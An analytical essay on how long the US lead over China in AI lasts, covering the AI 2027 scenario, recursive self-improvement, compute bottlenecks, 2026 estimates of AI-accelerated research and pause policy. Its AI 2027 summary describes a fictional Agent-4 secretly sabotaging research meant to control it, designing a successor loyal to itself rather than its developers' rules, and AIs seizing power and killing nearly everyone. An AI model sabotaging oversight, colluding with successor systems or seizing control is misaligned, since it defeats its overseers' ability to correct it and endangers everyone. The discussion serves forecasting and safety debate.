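The best-known version is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and its Chinese rival DeepCent. *AI 2027* draws on past trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The five writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), although their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought the events of 2027 could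 plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower.

### The lag and the speed-ups in the scenario

AI 2027 expresses AI's contribution as a research speed-up. At a speed-up of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The figure covers the whole research process, including the time spent running experiments.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's research speed-up | DeepCent's position |
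|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Not given |
| Mid-2026 | Not given | About 6 months behind |
| January 2027 | 3 | Not given |
| March 2027 | 4 | Has stolen OpenBrain's January model |
| June 2027 | 10 | Not given |
| August 2027 | 25 | 2 months behind, with a speed-up of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 | 2 months behind |

The six-month lag for mid-2026 takes into account the delay between developing a model and releasing it. *AI 2027* argues in a note that DeepSeek's R1 was further behind than the one-month gap between its release and o1's suggests, because OpenAI had probably had a comparable model for some months by then.

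In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the model OpenBrain had been training in January, and DeepCent's lag drops from six months to two. They take out about three terabytes in some 25 pieces in under two hours. China's leaders had considered stealing the previous model, but they feared they would get only one chance because OpenBrain would tighten its security after any theft.

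The theft gives DeepCent a model but not OpenBrain's computing power, and OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-3, by March. A remaining spy passes on algorithmic secrets until August, when the US government wiretaps employees and catches the spy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes China as keeping "near-parity" as a result. Without the theft and the leaks, DeepCent would have had to make the same progress with its own research and about half of OpenBrain's computing power.

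### How much progress a few months can hold

If research speeds up fivefold, a laboratory makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in 30. A rival six months behind is then missing research that would once have taken 30 months.

That calculation applies only to algorithms. The authors attribute about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, and AI researchers don't make chips arrive any sooner. With a speed-up of 5 on one half and none on the other, overall progress is

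0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3

times as fast, so the six-month lag holds 18 months of overall progress. The authors make the same correction for June 2027, when a research speed-up of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

In the scenario, the lag gets shorter but represents more progress. In mid-2026, the lag is six months and the speed-up is 1.5, so the lag equals nine months of algorithmic progress at the old pace. In August 2027, the lag is only two months, but OpenBrain's speed-up rose from 10 to 25 during those two months, so the lag equals between 20 and 50 months of progress at the old pace.

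### Why the lag can stay the same while the gap grows

Self-improvement widens the leader's gap in capability because the leader is always moving faster, but it doesn't necessarily increase the follower's lag in months.

Suppose that a laboratory's rate of progress depends only on how capable its AI already is. Write C for capability and f for the rule that turns capability into speed:

dC/dt = f(C).

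The leader follows a path C(t). The follower obeys the same rule but reaches the leader's starting level L months later. Its path is then F(t) = C(t − L), because

dF/dt = C′(t − L) = f(C(t − L)) = f(F).

If f is smooth enough for the starting level to determine the rest of the path, the follower repeats the leader's path L months later, so the lag stays at L however fast the leader accelerates. But the capability gap is C(t) − C(t − L), which is roughly L × f(C) when L is short, so it grows in proportion to the leader's speed.

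In an invented example, the follower is six months behind the leader, and capability is measured in months of progress at the old pace. The leader progresses at that pace for the first half-year, then at 2, 5 and 10 times that pace over the next three half-years.

| Month | Leader's speed-up over the past 6 months | Leader's total progress | Follower's total progress | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
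| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 months |
| 12 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 6 months |
| 18 | 5 | 48 | 18 | 30 | 6 months |
| 24 | 10 | 108 | 48 | 60 | 6 months |

The gap grows tenfold and the lag doesn't change. If f kept increasing, the gap would grow without limit.

The lag changes only if the follower passes through the same levels of capability at a different speed than the leader did. If its speed at each level is k times the leader's, it covers in one month what took the leader k months, so its lag grows by 1 − k months. With less compute or weaker staff, k is below 1 and the lag grows. If the leader's results leak, k can rise above 1 and the lag shrinks. The lag also shrinks if chips improve for everyone, because the follower then reaches each level with better hardware than the leader had.

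DeepCent's numbers in *AI 2027* are consistent with this. In August its speed-up is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25, a difference that *AI 2027* attributes mainly to DeepCent's shortage of compute. But OpenBrain's speed-up was 10 in June, so a follower on the same path, two months behind, would also have a speed-up of 10 in August. The effect of the shortage appears by November, when DeepCent is three months behind in the version of events where nobody slows down. From August to November, DeepCent made the progress that OpenBrain had made from June to August. It took three months to do what took OpenBrain two, so k is about two-thirds.

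### Two endings and a two-month lead

In September 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its safety researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, including signs that it is quietly sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. The main argument for carrying on is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

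In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than follow OpenBrain's rules. China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development, but the US refuses because it is winning. By 2030 the AIs have taken control, and they kill nearly everyone.

In the other ending, the vote is 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and trains a new model, Safer-1, that reasons in plain English so that people can check what it is doing. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead, and DeepCent has an AI of similar ability.

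Extra compute rescues the slower strategy. The President uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of five other US companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 per cent to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. Over the following months, OpenBrain slowly regains a lead, and people stay in control of its AI.

So the two-month lead allows about two months of safety work, and the good ending needs more than that. If DeepCent had had as much compute as OpenBrain, it would probably have pulled ahead while OpenBrain was retraining. A one-year lead would have made the slower choice much less risky, but only if OpenBrain's leaders had been willing to use that time for safety work. In the first ending, the committee votes to continue with the same two-month lead.

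*AI 2027* doesn't recommend either course. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan, defended by Larsen, for the US and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Under an agreement like that, neither country would have to give up part of its lead to do safety work.

### What the authors have revised

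The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has updated its forecasts several times. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimate that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. If it continued at 75 per cent of that pace, a leading company would have what they call an Automated Coder in mid-2027, an AI so useful for programming that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI.

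A simple extrapolation in the same update gives a later date. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months,

or until some time in 2028. Both dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, with no pauses for safety and no government intervention.

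The AI 2027 team judges that "about six months behind" was basically right for China in mid-2026. It cites a gap of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index but suspects the real gap is longer, because a four-month lag would mean that China already had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 performed similarly to Mythos Preview on one exploit-building test, but that does not show that it is as capable in general.

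Other parts of the mid-2026 forecast did not come true. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI research into one project and gives it nearly half the national supply of AI compute. The authors, who say they are not China experts, have seen no sign of this. They also expected the leading US company to be secure against organised criminals and disgruntled employees by then, and they now think that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is. With its research less centralised, China would advance more slowly than DeepCent does in the scenario, but weaker US security would make it easier for China to catch up by theft.

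The authors also now expect a somewhat slower acceleration. Their earlier model let a laboratory benefit from a better algorithm immediately, while the new one includes the time it takes to train a model that uses it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. To allow for steps the model leaves out, Halstead adds a one-in-four chance that going from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything takes at least six months. In that case, a rival four months behind will have its own Automated Coder before the leader reaches that level.

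### When self-improvement would run away

AI that helps with AI research creates a feedback loop, which can accelerate or fade. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of the institute Forethought examine when it would accelerate. Better software makes automated researchers more productive, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress speeds up if each doubling of research output raises the automated researchers' productivity by more than it raises the effort needed for the next doubling.

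Suppose, for example, that AI software takes 12 months to double in quality, and that each doubling also doubles the amount of research done each month. The time the next doubling takes then depends on how much more research it needs than the previous one.

| Effort compared with the previous doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
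| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 |

With a factor of 1.6, each doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the last. All the doublings together, however many there are, would fit into

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

No real process can double infinitely many times in five years, so the formula must stop applying at some point. With a factor of 2.5, AI still does all the research and keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

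The factor also determines how much progress a lag represents. With a factor of 1.6, a six-month lag is half as long as the first doubling takes, but longer than the entire fifth doubling. With a factor of 2.5, it is only 20% of the time the fifth doubling takes.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and expresses it as a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. On this view, self-improvement takes off when this number passes its threshold, not when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. A follower could therefore have a model nearly as capable as the leader's and still be below the threshold.

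Nobody has measured the factor well. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for acceleration, and argues that the existing data are weak and the models misspecified. A few successful rounds would not settle the matter either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner, and that checking each improvement may take more and more resources.

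In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The argument that months are decisive depends mostly on the software loop, because building chip factories takes years. If the leader's advantage depended on new factories, a rival several months behind would have plenty of time to respond.

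### Compute and experiments as bottlenecks

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a laboratory had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, the main effect might be a longer wait to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether clever thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high σ means that more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and a σ of zero means that it can't. One standard formula for research output, with equal weight on compute K and researchers' labour N, is

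output = (½K^ρ + ½N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

The next table shows what happens if AI multiplies labour by 100 and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

With σ at 0.5, output can never more than double, even with unlimited labour.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from data on AI companies' research and gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so compute might not hold back self-improvement. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and puts σ close to zero, so compute could be a bottleneck. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are enough to find out what works in a large AI model. If they are,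 automated researchers can run many of them on existing chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists further possible shortages of data, of compute for training new models and running the automated researchers, and of human labour if AI can do only part of the research. A gain on general tests might not relieve any of these shortages because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, better performance on general tasks may not improve the activities that limit research.

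*AI 2027* already assumes large bottlenecks in AI research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. That is equivalent to 1.5 million such programmers, yet research goes only four times as fast. Critics who say limited compute would slow research are therefore disputing how much of a slowdown *AI 2027* assumes, especially for the later speed-ups of 25 and 50 times.

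AI 2027 also expects diminishing returns. In its hypothetical example, AI makes research 100 times faster at a point when human researchers would have needed another five to ten years to reach hard limits. The automated researchers would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off.

A plateau like that would make a lead temporary. The leader would have a very large advantage for a few weeks or months, but if both laboratories follow the same path, the follower reaches the plateau L months after the leader and the gap in capability closes.

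Compute bottlenecks have two opposite effects on the value of a US lead. They slow the acceleration, so each month of lag represents less progress. But they also make research speed depend more on chips, and the US has many more of them than China, so the lag is more likely to grow.

### Whether the leader could do something irreversible in time

Even if the US reached self-improving AI first and the capability gap became enormous, China would still reach the same level some months later. Being first would decide the outcome only if the US could use those months to do something that China could not later undo.

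Hacking is the most plausible way to do this quickly, because it needs no factories. Thousands of copies of a model could look for weaknesses at once and exploit them before defenders responded. In *AI 2027*, US defence officials ask whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and China's leader fears that advanced AI would let the US bring about regime change in China.

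The leader could extend its lead by slowing its rival's project without destroying it. By February 2028 in the slowdown ending, US cyberattacks are reducing the speed of China's AI progress by 40 per cent. If DeepCent would otherwise have kept pace along the same path, k falls to 0.6 and the lag grows by 0.4 months each month. After ten months the US lead would be four months longer, and the US could use the extra time for more sabotage. A short lead can become permanent this way if the attacks keep working.

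Anything that requires manufacturing takes longer. *AI 2027* imagines underwater drones that follow enemy submarines so that the US could destroy China's nuclear deterrent in one strike, and suggests that this might take a few thousand of them. Even with superintelligent managers, the authors put the doubling time of a fully automated robot economy at about a year. At that rate, a three-month head start gives the leader

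2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19

times as many robots and factories as its rival, an advantage of 19 per cent. A lead worth years of software research is worth much less on an assembly line.

Organisations also take time to adopt what laboratories invent. In the scenario, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the US military's use of OpenBrain's models in late 2026. AI 2027 assumes that special economic zones later remove many of these obstacles, and that officials hand more and more decisions to AI because it gives good advice. If officials insisted on testing each new system for a few months before relying on it, a two-month lead could end before the first system entered service.

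In both endings of *AI 2027*, the US lead ends in a deal with China, not a US victory. In the race ending, OpenBrain is three months ahead in November 2027, but by 2029 both countries have formidable new weapons and negotiate a settlement, which their AIs use to take power. In this scenario, a lead of a few months affects how much risk OpenBrain takes and what terms the US can get, but it does not let the US disarm China before China catches up.

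A rival that believed the lead would be decisive would also have reason to act before the leader could use it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to respond to a bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a country can't count on keeping a decisive lead.

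By stealing the leader's model weights, a rival could achieve a similar effect without bombing the leader's data centres. It would have to repeat the theft, though, because each stolen model would become obsolete as fast as the leader improved.

Sabotage works as a deterrent only if the follower finds out in time and can do real damage, and neither is certain. If AI makes algorithmic research 25 times faster, intelligence that arrives a month late misses progress that would have taken 25 months at the old pace. In *AI 2027*, the US retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious harm because China has disconnected its main site from outside networks. Missiles would do more damage but could start a war between nuclear powers, so a government might hesitate until its rival's advantage was too large to reverse.

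## What AI-led research in 2026 shows, and what a lead is for

By autumn 2026, AI was doing a measurable part of the research at the leading US laboratories. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. How much progress a laboratory can make during a lead of a few months depends on how much AI speeds up its research, which neither figure measures. In November, outside evaluators estimated that Anthropic's research speed-up was about twofold.

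### How Anthropic measured Claude's share

The 26 per cent comes from grading tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated it. The scale, which Epoch AI proposed, runs from level 0, where no AI is involved, to level 5, where AI works entirely by itself.

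Anthropic defines level 4, "leading", as Claude being able to complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). About 90 per cent of the work had reached at least "collaboration", where Claude does large chunks under close human direction, but none had reached level 5.

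One Claude model was therefore grading another, and the two may make the same mistakes about what counts as leading. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators will monitor these figures.

Even an accurate share would not show how much faster the research goes. Suppose a project has 100 tasks that each used to take a researcher one day, and Claude takes over 26 of them.

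| What happens to the researchers' time | Days needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| They spend half a day checking each of Claude's 26 tasks | 87 | 1.15 |
| They spend no time on Claude's tasks, and the other 74 take as long as before | 74 | 1.35 |
| They spend no time on Claude's tasks, and Claude halves the time for the other 74 | 37 | 2.7 |

The share is 26 per cent in every row. The table also leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, which Claude can't shorten without more chips or smaller experiments.

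The figure for code comes from the documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports from the same filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and now do that part 45 times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/45) ≈ 1.96

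times as fast. The other half of the job limits the gain to a factor of two, however fast the coding becomes.

If every result needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, and engineers split their time equally between the two, faster coding could at most double the amount of code, according to a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR. A 45-fold increase must therefore include a lot of code that engineers would not have bothered to write before, or more lines for the same result. One participant in the discussion describes testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

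### An outside estimate of the speed-up

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

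The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

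Outsiders can't check most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

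Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace is now twice the old one, then without AI it would be 1.2 times the old one.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious at first. In an August report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's best estimate in a non-public version of the report was only slightly under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. By early November, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company saw a drastic acceleration as imminent.

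Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) also estimates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must be if overall progress has doubled.

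The first step separates algorithms from compute. If better algorithms normally supply a share s of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then algorithms have to improve a times as fast, where

s × a + (1 − s) = 2.

The value of a is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. In the second step, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour then has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

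Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. That agreement is weak support because people are poor at judging such effects on their own work, as METR (2026) noted in May when it criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled, a three-month lead now represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before October 2025. The lead should also be growing, unless Chinese laboratories have accelerated too. A follower still moving at the old pace would fall another half a month behind every month, so a three-month lag would double in six months.

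The public lags have not grown this way. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Moonshot's release-day lag fell between July and November. Chinese laboratories may have sped up as well, or most of the acceleration may be in models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit an unchanged pace with a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out.

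### Figures from other laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it achieves. Until June, there had been fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

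OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as much as these numbers. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more compute. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene at least once. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

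OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. It has not published a speed-up comparable to METR's. Its 3.1 can't be compared with Anthropic's 26 per cent, because OpenAI could double the 3.1 by having more agents watch over training runs, without handing any more research decisions to AI.

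At Google, AI generates about half of all new code. Google DeepMind has also reported a small but more direct effect on its models. In May 2025 it said its coding agent AlphaEvolve had cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent by finding a faster way to perform a calculation used in training.

Chinese laboratories have made similar claims. When the Shanghai company MiniMax released its M2.7 model in March 2026, it said the model had taken part in its own development and could handle 30 to 50 per cent of the workflow in one research team. MiniMax also had M2.7 revise its own scaffold over more than 100 rounds, in which the model examined failures, changed the code, ran tests and kept or reversed each change. MiniMax reported a 30 per cent improvement on its internal tests. A better scaffold makes an existing model more useful but does not change the model itself, so this is a weaker form of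 self-improvement than training a successor.

### Whether the published lags measure ability at AI research

A Chinese laboratory that is three months behind on general tests could be further behind, or closer, in using AI to do research. Ho's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ proposes tracking the automation of AI research task by task, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of ordinary jobs. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases, using a scheme from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them.

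The benchmarks behind the published lags mostly test how well a model can build things. CAISI's software tests, for example, require a model to fix a bug or rewrite a program, but not to decide which of ten experiments should get a thousand chips for a week. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but the measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

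Some public tests come closer to research. In CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks still can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

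In an internal experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice was at least as good 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Running Chinese models on the same decisions would show how far they lag in something close to research judgement, but only Anthropic has the sessions.

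MiniMax did compare its model with US models on a test of machine-learning engineering. In MLE-bench Lite, a model enters 22 past competitions, each of which requires it to train a smaller model for a given purpose. It earns a medal if its result would have won one against the human entrants. MiniMax reported that M2.7 won medals in 66.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 71.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 75.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. All three models came out within about six weeks of each other, so the results show a gap in scores but not how many months behind M2.7 was. The test also does not measure how well a model chooses what to work on, because each competition has a fixed goal and a clear score.

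Results in neighbouring fields suggest the lag in AI research could be longer than the general lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every model on command-line tasks but trailed Opus 5.5 by 25 points on computer-based scientific research tasks. This is weak evidence, because AI research involves more coding and less laboratory science than most fields.

### Keeping the lead or spending it

People who accept that self-improvement has begun disagree about what the US should do with its lead. Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) for keeping advanced chips out of China. One of his reasons was that AI systems will eventually help build smarter AI systems, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. METR's estimate makes this argument more urgent. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

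By September 2026, Amodei was calling for a coordinated slowdown while still supporting export controls. The two positions are consistent if the lead is used for safety work, because the further ahead US companies are, the longer they can spend on it before a less careful rival overtakes them. Leopold Aschenbrenner had planned to use the lead this way.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. But he thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn calls this argument circular, because the danger from powerful AI becomes a reason to build more powerful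 AI.

According to Pachocki's second argument, a lead is valuable only if the company uses it to build defences. A company that used all of its extra time to train the next model would be as unprepared for each new danger as a company with no lead.

### What an eleven-day pause costs

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. The table compares that pause with the six-week delay that Amodei announced for Anthropic's next model and the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, called for in an open letter in March 2023.

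| Pause | Share of a three-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 12% | 5% |
| 6 weeks | 46% | 17% |
| 6 months | 200% | 75% |

A six-month halt would last longer than the US lead as measured by the Progress Index, but would leave two months of the lead that CAISI estimates.

These percentages are upper limits in some respects, because they hold only if all leading US companies stop and the pause halts useful work. If OpenAI pauses and Anthropic doesn't, the US frontier may not slow at all. The second condition was not met in August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent, but the amount assigned to other models rose by 17 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline.

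Suppose the diverted computing is half as useful as before. It would then recover 0.85 × 0.5, or about 43 per cent, of the work lost in an eleven-day pause, leaving a delay of a little over six days. The delay would be longer if researchers also needed several days to restart their training runs.

The value of a short pause depends mostly on what people do during it. OpenAI used much of the Astra computing power in late July and early August to test safety and security improvements. Eleven days is enough time to fix a known fault in a training environment, but probably not enough for research on a problem nobody yet knows how to solve.

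### The lag in debates on pauses, bans and talks

In July 2026, officials and analysts in Washington were mainly debating how to keep the US lead. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described the lead as shrinking from years to months and now to weeks, and listed three questions this raised: how tightly to control access to the best US models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

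Other tests at the time showed lags of several months. A government could have taken a long pause if it believed the lag was eight months, but no pause at all if it believed the lag was only weeks.

Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that institutions and alignment research can keep up. The Decoder reports that the company wants a pause that others can verify. Verification matters because, if the US wants to stay ahead, it can pause without China only for as long as its lead lasts.

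How long that is depends on the pace at which the leader built its lead. Measure progress in months at the pace before October 2025. A company that advances at twice that pace and is three months ahead has six months of progress in hand. If it stops completely and its rival continues at 1.5 times the old pace, the rival catches up in

6 / 1.5 = 4 months.

With an eight-month lead, the rival needs almost 11 months. It could take longer still if it depends on distillation.

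Some US politicians want to ban recursive self-improvement specifically. Such a ban would slow progress without stopping it. By METR's estimates, Anthropic would drop from twice the old pace to 1.2 times if it stopped using AI for research and kept everything else. Against the same rival, its lead of six months' progress would then shrink by 0.3 months' progress each month and last 20 months. This calculation is very uncertain because the 80 per cent figure it depends on is METR's tentative guess. It is also hard to say where the ban would start to apply, because Claude already writes nearly all of Anthropic's code.

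The US and China held talks on AI in autumn 2026. In an agreement between them, the type of limit matters as much as its length. If both countries pause AI development for six months, the US keeps its lead. If they agree not to exceed a certain level of capability, the US reaches that level first and stops, and China catches up some months later. The US therefore has reason to prefer a pause of equal length, while China has reason to prefer a shared capability limit.

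A pause of equal length in both countries would also distort the published lags. The days would still be counted, so a three-month lag would grow to nine months during a six-month pause, even though neither side had gained anything. Someone who didn't know this could mistake the increase for evidence that China was keeping the agreement and the US was breaking it.

The size of the US lead affects how willing each side is to agree to a joint slowdown. If the lead is only a few weeks, US companies can't do much safety work by themselves, so they gain more from an agreement, but even a small violation would let China overtake them. A large lead makes the US safer against cheating but gives China more reason to suspect that the agreement is meant to keep it behind.

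### The danger of thinking in terms of a race

Some researchers think talk of a race makes AI more dangerous whoever is ahead. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk can do harm even if no race is taking place, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety, makes cooperation look like weakness and can provoke the rivalry it describes.

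An earlier mathematical model casts doubt on the value of measuring the lag at all. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much to invest in safety, and investing more slows it down. The less the winning team has invested, the more likely a disaster is. In the model, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities.

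A company that knows it is three months ahead can spend up to three months on safety work and still win. If it learns that its rival is only two weeks behind, it will cut that work to two weeks. A company that knows nothing about its rivals can't match its safety work to its lead so precisely, and in the model this tends to make it more careful.

The model assumes that each team cares about winning and can't make agreements. Where agreements are possible, measurements can help each side tell whether the other is keeping its promises. The model does show why underestimating the lag can do harm. If headlines describe a lead of several months as a few weeks, a laboratory may wrongly conclude that it has no time for safety work.

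People usually reply that the rivalry is real and that describing it differently won't end it. A company that slows down alone still has to worry about less cautious competitors, including those in its own country.

### If use matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that a lead of months in inventing AI matters little to a country's power. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines earlier industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States rose faster because it spread new ways of making machinery throughout its economy. It had many ordinary mechanical engineers who could adapt the methods to their own factories. Ding thinks the country that trains enough people to use AI widely will likewise benefit most, and that this takes decades. He has also argued that China is weaker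 at spreading new technologies than at inventing them.

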